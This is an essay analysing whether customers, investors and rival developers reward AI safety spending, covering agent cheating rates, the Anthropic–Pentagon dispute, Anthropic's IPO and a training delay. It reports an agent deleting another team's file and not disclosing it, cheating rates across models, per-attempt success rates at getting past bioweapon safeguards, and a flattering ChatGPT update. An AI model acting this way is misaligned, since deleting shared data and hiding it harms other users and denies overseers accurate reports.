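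In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished the task without reporting the deletion.

The rates below come from Gray Swan and from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
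|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The range among Google DeepMind's models, from 8% to almost 63%, is a problem for reputation because buyers mostly know developers by name. In this case, they can infer little from the name about how a particular model will behave.

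A customer has good reason to care about cheating but may not notice it, because cheating often makes a task look finished. For example, the team that asked for more storage space got it, and only the other team lost a file.

Price matters even to a buyer who knows the rates. Suppose a careful model costs *p*<sub>s</sub> per task and cheats with probability *c*<sub>s</sub>, while a cheap one costs *p*<sub>u</sub> and cheats with probability *c*<sub>u</sub>. Each case of cheating does *D* dollars of damage, and the buyer bears a share θ of it. If the models are otherwise equal, the buyer should choose the careful one when

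$$p_s - p_u < \theta\,(c_u - c_s)\,D$$

Suppose a careful model costs $3 a task and cheats on 1% of tasks, while a cheap one costs $1 and cheats on 21%, and each instance of cheating causes $50 of damage on average. The careful model then prevents an average of $10 of damage per task for an extra $2. A buyer who bears all the damage should pay the extra, but one who bears a tenth of it would save only $1 and should choose the cheap model, even though the careful one would be better for everyone together.

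There is some sign that businesses make more use of models that cheat less. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic have the seven lowest cheating rates, and the two companies also rank highest in Ramp's comparison of business customers. But both also sell some of the most capable models, so businesses might have chosen them even if their models cheated more.

Other evidence suggests the opposite. Open-weight models from the Chinese companies Moonshot and Z.ai and the American chipmaker Nvidia had some of the highest cheating rates. Anysphere acknowledged in March 2026 that it had built its Composer 2 coding model on one of Moonshot's models. Anysphere trained that model much further, so Gray Swan's rates may not apply to Composer 2. Price can also change which models people use very quickly. In the autumn of 2025, xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 became the most used model on OpenRouter, a marketplace that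 gives programmers access to many models, while several coding tools were offering it for free.

None of these choices was a response to Gray Swan's figures, which are only days old. A fair test would compare models with similar prices and abilities but different rates of cheating, and check whether businesses switch to those that cheat less over the next few months. InternetUA reports that one aim of the tracker is to help businesses judge the risks of adopting a model. If businesses use it that way, the scores could raise both the chance that a developer's carelessness is discovered and the share of customers who leave.

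### What a buyer can check

Buyers pay most readily for reliability, because they can test it. An online store can run two models on last month's customer complaints and count the mistakes. Data security is harder to observe, but a buyer can require it in a contract or, like Airbnb, choose where the model runs.

Buyers pay for compliance because the law requires it. An American hospital cannot legally send patient records to an outside supplier without an agreement on how the supplier will protect them, so a developer that won't sign one loses the sale. This demand is dependable, but it would shrink if the rules were loosened.

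Most buyers see no benefit from a model's resistance to misuse. Gray Swan also measures how often a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards against helping with biological weapons. The rate is 2.9% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% for Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts succeed independently of each other, someone who tries ten times has about a 25% chance of succeeding at least once with Astra and a 47% chance with Neon. That difference could matter a great deal to potential victims, but a support desk would get equally good summaries from either model.

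On Gray Swan's tests, Astra resists biological and chemical misuse better than Neon and also cheats less. This fits the idea that the same training can help both customers and people who aren't customers. But this is only one pair of models, and OpenAI may have funded each improvement separately.

Buyers care about some harm to outsiders when it happens under their own name. An airline would not want its booking assistant to insult passengers' relatives or produce abusive pictures, even if no passenger were harmed. But that concern doesn't extend to what a stranger does with the same model through another account, or to how the developer contains models it has not released.

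### When buyers want fewer limits

Some safety work that protects third parties annoys customers. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes how OpenAI and Anthropic presented new models in September. OpenAI warned that its safeguards might mistake legitimate work for hacking and slow or stop it. Anthropic told customers that its safeguards would intervene 85% less often on medical and biology questions and, for some users, about 60% less often on cybersecurity.

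A filter can interrupt customers less often without weakening protection. For example, one that learns to tell a cancer researcher from a bioterrorist is better for both customers and the public. But customers notice false alarms and don't see the attacks that a filter stops, so customer pressure alone will push developers to reduce false alarms, whether by making filters more accurate or more lenient.

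The Pentagon did much more than complain. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use it for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. In February 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk.

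Anthropic's limits mainly protected people who were not its customers, such as civilians under surveillance, and the customer saw them as a defect. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing national-security functions. A commercial client might worry, to a lesser degree, that a supplier that restricts its product to protect outsiders could one day restrict something the client relies on.

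The courts have so far split. In August, a federal judge in California found that one designation was "unlawful retaliation" and that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security (Kelley 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a second designation, made under a different law. That ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it on defense work. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

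The contract itself was a small loss, since its full $200 million is little more than 1% of the $16.8 billion in revenue that Mowshowitz reports for Anthropic's third quarter. The Pentagon can do more damage through its contractors, who must avoid Claude on its projects whatever they think of the dispute, whereas an ordinary customer who dislikes a supplier's limits can withdraw only its own business. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, reports that Anthropic also warned investors that its views on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action".

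The same refusal brought Anthropic new consumers. If one million of them stayed and paid $20 a month, they would bring in $240 million a year, more than the Pentagon contract's total value. A developer can therefore profit from a costly stand on behalf of strangers, at least when the stand is simple to explain and leads the news for a week. Few people will hear about less visible safety work, such as halving the failure rate of a developer's bioweapon safeguards.

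## What investors reward

Anthropic's refusal to loosen its limits for the Pentagon attracted consumers, but developers also depend on investors' money. If investors preferred careful developers, their money could pay for safety work that customers ignore.

Investors can refuse to buy a careless developer's shares, which makes it more expensive for the developer to raise money. They can also buy shares and press for more safety work by voting or talking privately to managers. Investors who own shares in nearly every company have a financial interest in opposing anything that could damage the whole economy.

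### Refusing to buy

A company's cost of capital is the yearly return its investors expect. If that is 10%, the company should build a new data center only when it expects the investment to return more than 10% a year. When some investors refuse to hold a company's shares, the others must hold more. They will do so only at a lower price, which raises their expected return and therefore the company's cost of capital.

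In 2021, the economists Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen worked out how large this effect is. If the shunned shares are about as volatile as the others, the shunned companies' cost of capital rises by approximately

$$\Delta \approx M \cdot \frac{k}{1-k} \cdot w \cdot (1-\rho^2)$$

Here *M* is the extra return that investors demand for holding shares instead of safe bonds, and *k* is the fraction of investors' wealth held by those who join the boycott. The boycotted companies make up a fraction *w* of the stock market, and ρ is the correlation between their returns and those of the other companies.

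The last factor is usually the main reason the effect is so small. If oil shares rise and fall almost exactly as other shares do, an investor with no objection to oil can hold more of them at hardly any extra risk, and so needs hardly any extra return. If *M* is 6%, 2% of wealth joins the boycott, the boycott covers half the market, and ρ is 0.95, the cost of capital rises by 0.006 percentage points.

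Berk and van Binsbergen estimated that ethical investing in the United States changes companies' cost of capital by 0.0044 percentage points. They calculated that ethical investors would need to own more than 80% of all investable wealth to change it by one percentage point. They also could not detect an effect when companies joined or left an index of responsible firms.

A single AI developer is a smaller target for a boycott than half the market, but its share price swings more and follows other shares less closely. For one volatile company, the formula must also be multiplied by the square of the company's volatility relative to the market's. Suppose a developer makes up 2% of the market, is three times as volatile as the market, and has a correlation of 0.5 with other shares. If investors with 10% of all wealth refuse to hold it, its cost of capital rises by 0.09 percentage points. On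 $100 billion of new capital, that adds $90 million a year, less than 4% of the $2.4 billion ceiling on Anthropic's yearly safety compute.

The formula assumes that investors with no objection to a company will readily buy the shares that boycotters sell. Many won't, because index funds and pension funds with fixed rules can't buy more of a share just because its price falls. The economist Philippe van der Beck found that money flowing into ESG funds noticeably raised the prices of the shares they favored, which suggests that a boycott could move prices more than the formula predicts.

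Niels Gormsen, Kilian Huber and Sangmin Oh studied the cost of capital that managers believe their companies face. Before 2016, green and polluting companies reported about the same figure. Since then, green companies have reported a figure about one percentage point lower on average. That gap is more than 200 times Berk and van Binsbergen's estimate. Managers' beliefs matter because managers decide what to build. A one-point gap would cost an AI developer with $100 billion of capital $1 billion a year, which is not small compared with its safety budget. But ethical shareholders may not have caused the whole gap, because polluters may also expect carbon taxes or reluctant lenders.

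Tobacco, alcohol and gambling shares are an older test. In 2009, Harrison Hong and Marcin Kacperczyk reported that these shares earned higher returns than comparable ones, as expected if many investors avoid them. David Blitz and Frank Fabozzi later found that the advantage disappeared once they accounted for other traits of these companies, such as high profitability. The size of the effect is still disputed, but even if the higher estimates are right, the effect depends on investors knowing which companies to avoid. Tobacco companies are easy to identify, but even specialist raters disagree about which AI developers investors should avoid.

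### What ethical investors pay for

Investors who want to do good may not consider how much good their money does. In an experiment published in 2023, Florian Heeb, Julian Kölbel and colleagues offered experienced private investors a choice between ordinary and sustainable investments. The sustainable investment saved half a tonne of carbon dioxide for some participants and five tonnes for others. Both groups were willing to pay substantially more for it than for the ordinary investment, but those offered ten times the benefit would not pay significantly more than the other group. The same was true among participants who described themselves as dedicated impact investors.

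When investors could compare several sustainable options, they paid more for the better ones, but they responded to the ranking rather than the absolute amount of carbon saved. Heeb and colleagues concluded that investors were mostly paying for a good feeling, which they got from any investment that counted as sustainable.

Jean-François Bonnefon, Augustin Landier and colleagues got a different result when they auctioned shares in companies that gave money to charity or took money from it. Bids rose and fell roughly in proportion to the amount given or taken. Sums of money are easier to compare than tonnes of carbon, which may explain the difference. However, bidders paid just as much when the charity would receive the money whether or not they bought the share. They seem to have wanted to own a company that does good rather than to change what it does.

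Both experiments suggest that investors give developers little reason to fund expensive safety work. If investors pay a fixed premium for a developer that counts as safe, the developer profits most by doing just enough to qualify. Safety rankings could help, since investors in the first experiment noticed relative performance, but investors would then reward the safest developer even if the whole group were careless.

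### When expensive capital backfires

Even a boycott that succeeds in raising a company's cost of capital could make the company behave worse. Samuel Hartzmark and Kelly Shue (2023) studied how large companies' emissions changed when their cost of capital rose or fell. Emissions hardly changed at green companies, such as insurers, because they had few to cut. Polluters emitted more per dollar of revenue when their cost of capital rose, and less when it fell.

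They attribute this to how managers weigh money now against money later. A cleaner plant costs a lot today and pays back over decades, while an old one brings in cash at once. A company that struggles to raise money needs the cash, so it keeps the old plant running. The average polluter emits hundreds of times as much per dollar of revenue as the average green company, so a small rise in polluters' emissions can outweigh any improvement elsewhere.

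Like the cleaner plant, work to prevent loss of control of future models brings benefits late, if at all. A developer short of money would probably cut that work before it cut sales staff, and it might release its next model sooner to bring in revenue. Trout saw the same danger in start-ups that worry more about falling behind than about an accident.

Other research gives reasons to doubt that cutting funding to a harmful company usually backfires. Daniel Green and Boris Vallee studied banks that stopped lending to coal companies. The companies most dependent on those banks borrowed less, shrank, and retired more coal plants. A company can pollute more per dollar of revenue and still pollute less in total if it becomes small enough. However, coal companies depend on a limited number of banks, and other investors can offset a boycott of publicly traded shares much more easily.

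Alex Edmans, Doron Levit and Jan Schneemeier argue that investors should not shun an entire dirty industry, because a company gains nothing by reforming if investors will avoid it anyway. They favor holding shares in a polluter that does better than its competitors. For AI, this would mean buying shares in the most careful developer and selling them if it fell behind on safety.

Whether the backfire result applies to AI depends mainly on the source of the danger. Withholding capital from a developer makes things worse if the danger comes from careless handling of models that it will train anyway. But if the danger comes from training ever more capable models, which costs tens of billions of dollars, a shortage of capital would slow that training. The shortage would have to affect every leading developer, because otherwise a less scrupulous one would buy the chips.

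### Votes and private pressure

Instead of selling their shares, investors can keep them and try to change the company. Eleonora Broccardo, Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales (2022) compared selling with voting in a theoretical model. In the model, voting leads companies to the best outcome for society if most investors care even slightly about other people. Selling achieves this only if nearly everyone cares a great deal, since selfish investors buy the shares that others sell.

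Voting is more powerful in the model because doing the right thing costs each shareholder so little. Suppose a developer worth $1.5 trillion is considering a safety measure that would cost it $3 billion. An investor with $10,000 of its shares would lose $20. Anyone with a modest concern for strangers should accept that loss if their vote might decide the matter.

Private pressure from investors has sometimes changed companies' practices. Elroy Dimson, Oğuzhan Karakaş and Xi Li examined 2,152 attempts by one large asset manager to improve the environmental, social or governance practices of 613 American companies between 1999 and 2009. About 18% succeeded. Share prices rose after the successes and did not fall after the failures, so the manager's clients lost nothing by trying. But an asset manager presumably picks requests that it expects to pay off, so the study is weaker evidence about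 whether investors would support costly measures to protect outsiders.

Shareholders at the large technology companies began voting on AI proposals soon after ChatGPT was released. Most of the proposals asked for a report and would not have been binding even if they had passed. The table gives approximate results from those first votes.

| Company | Meeting | What the proposal asked for | Votes in favor |
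|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | December 2023 | A report on misinformation made with its AI | 21% |
| Meta | May 2024 | A report on misinformation made with its AI | 17% |
| Amazon | May 2024 | A board committee on AI | 10% |
| Alphabet | June 2024 | A report on misinformation made with its AI | 18% |
| Microsoft | December 2024 | A report on how it obtains training data | 36% |

Misinformation mainly harms the public, so the votes on it are a rough measure of shareholders' concern for third parties. Support of about a fifth suggests some concern, but these proposals were only requests for information. A proposal to delay a profitable model would presumably get less support. The proposal on training data got the most, and on that issue Microsoft faced copyright lawsuits that put its shareholders' own money at risk.

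Founders' special shares explain part of the low support at Meta and Alphabet. Mark Zuckerberg controlled about 61% of the votes at Meta, so the proposal could not have passed without him. If he voted against it, more than 40% of the other votes were in favor. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together held about 51% of the votes at Alphabet. If they voted against the proposal there, more than a third of the other votes were in favor. Microsoft and Amazon had no controlling founder, and the proposals failed there too.

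Investors can also use private pressure against a board that tries to restrain a company. In *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*, Stokel-Walker (2026) recalls that OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid. He returned four days later, after a staff revolt and heavy pressure from investors, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving the board. An independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than to worries about product safety. Still, directors at other developers could see what might happen if they removed a chief executive whom investors wanted to keep.

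### Investors who own a bit of everything

The largest asset managers, such as BlackRock and Vanguard, own shares in almost every listed company. They gain little if one company profits by harming the others. Suppose a developer spends $3 billion on a safety program that lowers, by 0.1 percentage points, the chance of a disaster that would wipe out $10 trillion in share value. A fund that owns 5% of every company loses $150 million through the developer but avoids an expected loss of $500 million on its other shares.

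This argument partly addresses Shavell's point that a company can't lose more than it is worth. A diversified owner can also lose money on its shares across the rest of the stock market. It also has less reason to want developers to race, since customers who move from one listed developer to another stay within its portfolio.

However, the gain belongs mostly to the fund's clients. A manager that charges 0.05% a year would earn an extra $250,000 from that $500 million, which would not pay for many experts on AI safety. In work on climate change, the legal scholar Roberto Tallarita has argued that diversified funds have much weaker incentives than this theory suggests. Share portfolios bear only part of the harm that companies do, and a manager that sacrifices one company for the rest may breach its duty to clients whose funds hold mainly that company.

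Competition law is another obstacle. In 2024, Texas and other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, alleging that they had used their stakes in rival coal companies to reduce output. A joint effort by the same managers to slow several AI developers could lead to similar lawsuits. Index funds also can't hold OpenAI because it has not yet listed its shares.

### Anthropic's share sale

Anthropic's initial public offering (IPO) tested how investors treat a developer that presents itself as careful. The company sold shares at $83 each on November 18, 2026, and they began trading on the Nasdaq the next day. It raised $81.3 billion, more than any previous IPO, including SpaceX's $75 billion in June, as CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports. A separate private sale raised another $26 billion, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will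 put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026).

Buyers got little control in return. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that a company must file before selling shares in the United States, describes an unusual division of power:

- The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial stake in the company, elects a majority of the board. Its special shares earn no money.
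- The seven founders together hold 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the other directors, through a single share that also earns no money.
- The public's shares carry one vote each, while strategic business partners mostly hold shares with no vote.

*Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that investors with preferred shares elected one of the seven directors before the sale. NPR reports that the trust now picks four and the founders effectively control the other three. Outside shareholders therefore cannot replace the board if they think it spends too much or too little on safety.

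Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' profits against the interests of people affected by the company and a stated public purpose. Its purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce this balance, so a victim of misuse could not. Experts in the Associated Press story *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) say the company has wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society. The few other listed public benefit corporations, such as the eyewear seller Warby Parker, are far smaller and offer little guidance.

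This structure permits safety spending that shareholders dislike, but does not require it. The trust can also be weaker than it looks, because all seven founders and a majority of voting shareholders can together dissolve it. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees could together overrule it. Tallarita, the skeptic about diversified funds, told NPR that they might overrule it in a dispute over whether to hold back a model for more tests.

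Staff now have a lot of money at stake in such a dispute. NPR reports that Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold an estimated $232 billion of its shares, an average of about $44 million each, and that each founder's stake is worth more than $20 billion. A 10% fall in the share price would cost the average employee over $4 million on paper. Shareholders who lack the votes to dismiss anyone can therefore still put pressure on the people who decide about safety by selling their shares. On the day of the listing, Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would "not bend to either business nor political pressure."

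Nolan reports that Anthropic's IPO filing openly warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", of models that conceal their objectives, and of accidents so large that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover them. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, points out that these warnings cover what AI could cost Anthropic's shareholders and leave out the harm its products could do to everyone else. This is normal for a document meant to protect investors, but it means that an investor who read all 69,800 words would learn little about how much harm to outsiders each dollar of safety work prevents.

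Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had used the filing to play down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, so that it would sound like a normal company. If so, its managers and lawyers did not expect investors to pay extra for that willingness, since they had a strong reason to advertise anything that would have raised the price.

### The critics' statement and the share price

On the day Anthropic set its price, a coalition led by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement* (2026). The signers accuse Anthropic of racing to build AI that improves itself while warning that such AI could escape human control. They say it uses "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for rules that suit it. They conclude that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company".

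The signers disagree about much else. They include Nate Soares, who runs an institute that warns of extinction from AI, and Guillaume Verdon, who campaigns for faster AI development. Oliver Hart, who helped develop the theory that shareholder votes work better than boycotts, also signed. By November 24, there were more than 1,000 signers, according to the Center's newsletter, *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

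If the critics are right, investors may have rewarded a company that looked safe but did not act safely, as buyers did when they trusted TRUSTe's seal. Otherwise, a careful company had its reputation attacked at a very bad time. Either way, the sale went ahead at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, with no visible damage. Most large buyers had probably decided before the critics' statement appeared, so this shows only that the statement did not make buyers pull out at the last minute.

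The share price after the sale is even weaker evidence about safety. The shares opened at $111.50, briefly valuing the company at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, 2026). They ended the first day 17% above the offer price (The Irish Times, *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing*, 2026) and closed at $88.91 on the second. The following week they fell below $83. Investors are very unlikely to have changed their minds about Anthropic's safety that often in so few days.

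Some buyers had their own reasons to invest. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Google bought about $10 billion of shares and Broadcom about $1 billion. Both companies supply Anthropic with computing. Anthropic also set aside up to 20% of the offering for individual investors (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*). Some of them probably just wanted to own part of a famous AI company. A share in Anthropic is also a bet on its coding models, on AI in general, and on its chance of winning the race. There is no otherwise identical company with worse safety to compare it with.

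Anthropic has less need to please investors now that it has raised money from them. It had $131 billion in cash before the sale, according to Mowshowitz, and Zinner reports that it expected to keep about $117 billion from the public and private sales after fees, so it should now have nearly $250 billion. But it has also committed to spending $895.4 billion on compute, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Its cash covers a little over a quarter of that. The rest must come from customers, lenders or new shareholders, so the company can't ignore its share price for long.

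### What a delay costs

On November 30, eleven days after the listing, Amodei announced the training delay of at least six weeks. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company might extend the delay if by January it was not satisfied with its progress on alignment and on protecting the model's weights from theft. The company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models.

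Delay is expensive for a developer because its products age so quickly. Models less than six months old brought in over 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Revenue that quarter was $17 billion, 47% more than in the quarter before. If a six-week delay set back all of that growth by six of the quarter's 13 weeks, revenue would be lower by

$$1 - 1.47^{-6/13} \approx 16\%$$

or about $2.8 billion. The same calculation gives the cost of other setbacks.

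| Growth set back by | Revenue lost in the quarter | On $17 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 days | 1% | $0.2 billion |
| 14 days | 6% | $1.0 billion |
| 6 weeks | 16% | $2.8 billion |
| 90 days | 32% | $5.4 billion |

The $2.8 billion figure is a high-end illustration. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training rather than the release of a finished product, and its smaller-scale research continued. Some of its growth comes from new customers for existing models, which a training delay would not stop. Lost profit would also be smaller than lost revenue, because serving fewer requests takes less compute. But the loss would recur in later quarters if Anthropic never caught up, and customers who left for a better model might not come back. Anthropic's separate pause on releasing new advanced models could cost more, because that pause holds back products that are ready to sell.

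Investors did not seem to mind the delay. Nolan reports that the shares rose roughly 7% at the market open. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) cites Reuters for a rise of about 8% in early trading, to $98.85. Either rise would add more than $100 billion to the company's value, dozens of times the high-end estimate of the delay's cost.

The rise is weak evidence that investors reward caution, because Anthropic's shares had traded on only six earlier days, too few to show how they usually move. They had fallen by about 8% on the second of those days, so a move of this size was not unusual. Other news may also have affected the price. Over the weekend, rumors had spread that Anthropic had found a way to use AI to defeat encryption. Some investors may have been relieved when Amodei said that no incident lay behind the delay, while others may have taken the rumors as a sign of how capable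 Anthropic's models were. In the same essay, Amodei proposed laws that would slow Anthropic's rivals as well.

Even if investors did reward the delay, they would not be rewarding only the protection of outsiders. Model weights are among Anthropic's most valuable property, and a thief who copied them could sell the same service for less, so shareholders have a selfish reason to want better security.

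The delay may also have been too small to test investors' patience. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thinks the forecasting model slightly understates the effect. Research continues while the training run is on hold, so most of the progress still happens. If revenue growth were postponed by the same two to three days, the delay would cost about $200 million.

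Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop the next. Lifland expects this to matter more. If the company kept doing this throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, it would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and AI that can do nearly all office work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei wants the law to require of every developer, would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

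Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Whether shareholders will accept that depends on what they would lose otherwise. In the British study of financial misconduct, companies that had harmed their customers or investors lost 2.31% of their value beyond legal costs. For a company worth $1.5 trillion, that is about $35 billion. If lost revenue is counted as lost profit, a delay that cost $2.8 billion would pay for itself by lowering the chance of such a scandal by at least eight percentage points. The study found no reputational loss for companies that had harmed third parties. A shareholder who expected none would have no financial reason to accept even the $200 million delay.

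## How one developer's reputation affects its rivals

A developer loses less business from a delay if its rivals delay too. The commercial value of being careful therefore depends partly on what other developers do, and one developer's reputation can raise or lower its rivals' safety spending.

Safety spending goes up if customers, staff or regulators start to expect every developer to match the most careful one. It can go down if people judge the whole industry by its worst accident, because each developer then gains from its rivals' care and captures only part of the benefit of its own.

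Suppose a $100 million program would lower the chance of a scandal at one developer by one percentage point. The scandal would cost that developer $6 billion and each of its four rivals $2 billion. The program would save the developer an expected $60 million, so the developer won't pay for it alone. But it would save all five companies a combined $140 million in expectation, so the rivals have a reason to press for it or help fund it. They would have no such reason if the scandal instead sent customers to them and each gained $1 billion.

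### Anthropic's race to the top

Anthropic hopes its example will lead other developers to make their systems safer. Anthropic's *Making AI systems you can rely on* lists "Ignite a race to the top on safety" among the company's values, meaning that developers should have to compete to build the safest and most secure systems. It calls building such systems a collective responsibility and adds that "the market agrees".

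Dario Amodei has argued that a company that does well on safety without becoming less competitive puts pressure on its rivals through regulators, people choosing where to work, and sometimes customers. A rival that loses its best researchers to a more careful company might improve its safety work even if it loses no sales.

The main test so far is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023. Anthropic hoped that rivals would introduce similar policies, which might then become industry standards or shape new laws. In February 2026, it counted this as a success because OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. Amodei had earlier made the stronger claim, in an interview for the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series*, that within a few months the other companies "all followed suit".

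### How far safety policies spread

The dates don't support "all".

| Developer | First safety policy | Months after Anthropic's | Government pressure at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | December 2023 | 3 | Britain had asked developers to publish safety policies for its November summit |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | 8 | The Seoul summit opened days later |
| Meta, Microsoft, Amazon | February 2025 | 17 | The deadline set at Seoul fell that month |
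| xAI | August 2025 (draft in February) | 23 | The Seoul deadline had passed |

In August 2024, almost a year after Anthropic published its policy, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) could compare detailed policies from only three of the 16 companies that had signed the Seoul commitments. METR counted 12 companies with policies by March 2025, after which the count stopped rising. The deadline set at Seoul explains the increase better than pressure from customers does.

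METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signers that had published no framework, including France's Mistral and the Chinese companies Minimax and Zhipu. Alibaba and Moonshot, whose models some American companies now build on, never signed.

Anthropic's example still mattered because, according to GovAI, many companies modeled their frameworks on its policy. It seems Anthropic provided a template, which drew on an idea METR had introduced, and governments set the deadline. Without the template, the Seoul pledge might have produced vaguer documents.

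Rivals more often copied the less expensive parts of safety policies. All 12 policies that METR compared in December included some safeguards for released models and a procedure for updating the policy. Nine included conditions for holding back a release, and eight included conditions for halting development.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the 12 documents against 65 criteria taken from other dangerous industries. No company scored above 35% overall. A company that adopted the best existing practices among the 12 would have scored 52%, so the scores may be low because companies chose to promise less than they could do. In a race to the top, companies should be closing that gap. On governance, Anthropic scored 49%, OpenAI 35%, Microsoft 25% and Amazon 21%. Like the outside safety grades, these scores measure what companies publish rather than what they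 do.

Developers' conduct offers some better evidence for the race to the top. In July 2025, two months after Anthropic activated its stronger safeguards against biological weapons, OpenAI applied its own to a new agent. Such safeguards protect third parties, so customers had little reason to ask for them. But OpenAI's framework already called for these measures, so Anthropic's move may have had little influence on the decision.

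That summer OpenAI and Anthropic also ran safety tests on each other's models and published the results, including unflattering ones. Anthropic has faced pressure too. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, publicly criticized the tests Anthropic used to rule out dangerous AI research abilities in one of its models.

Other practices slipped during the same period. In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without the safety report that usually accompanied its models, saying it was not a frontier model. The Financial Times reported that month that OpenAI was giving some testers days instead of the months they once had. xAI released Grok 4 in July but did not publish its safety report until August. There is little sign that these companies expected to lose business as a result, as they should have if customers were enforcing a standard.

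Weaker promises can also spread. Anthropic's first policy let it loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency" involving a reckless rival. GovAI notes that the second version, from October 2024, broadened this exception to cover any developer about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Six months later, OpenAI adopted a similar exception. Whether or not OpenAI copied the idea, other developers can more easily defend an exception that a careful company has already made.

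Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause could have a larger effect of this kind. GovAI worries that other companies will use it as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he hopes other companies will make similar changes. He thinks the new version, with its regular risk reports, reduces risk more than the old one did.

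The new policy also contains a promise that fits the race to the top well. If Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor uses more effective safeguards, it will make a significant effort to match them, provided it can do so at similar cost. Because of that condition, the promise would not cover a rival's expensive safeguard.

### The least careful developer

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, set out the main objections in an April 2025 essay, *Don't rely on a "race to the top"*, in his newsletter *Clear-Eyed AI*. He accepts that competition fixes some faults. That month, an update made ChatGPT flatter its users absurdly, even when they described bad ideas. Users complained, Sam Altman promised fixes, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. Adler argues that once one company solves such a problem, its competitors come under pressure to solve it too.

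But adequate safety requires every developer with a dangerous model to take enough care, and a race to the top may never get all of them to do so. Adler calls this the adoption problem. He cites the 17 months Meta took to publish a framework as evidence that even willing developers can be slow. He proposes to "lift up the floor" with minimum practices that bind everyone.

How much it matters if one developer doesn't follow its rivals in improving safety depends on the danger. Suppose five developers each have an independent 1% yearly chance of causing a catastrophic accident. The chance that at least one does is 4.9%. If four copy a careful leader's methods and cut their own risk to 0.1%, while the fifth does nothing, the total falls to 1.4%. This is a big improvement, so a race to the top can be worthwhile even if one developer doesn't join. But the total risk would still be 1% if the other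 four eliminated theirs.

Partial adoption does much less against deliberate misuse, because an attacker can choose the model. If four developers refuse to help with a pathogen and a fifth, equally capable one agrees, the attacker can use the fifth. The other four have paid for safeguards and frustrated some legitimate biologists, and the public is hardly safer. Their safeguards would still delay attackers if the fifth developer's models were a year behind.

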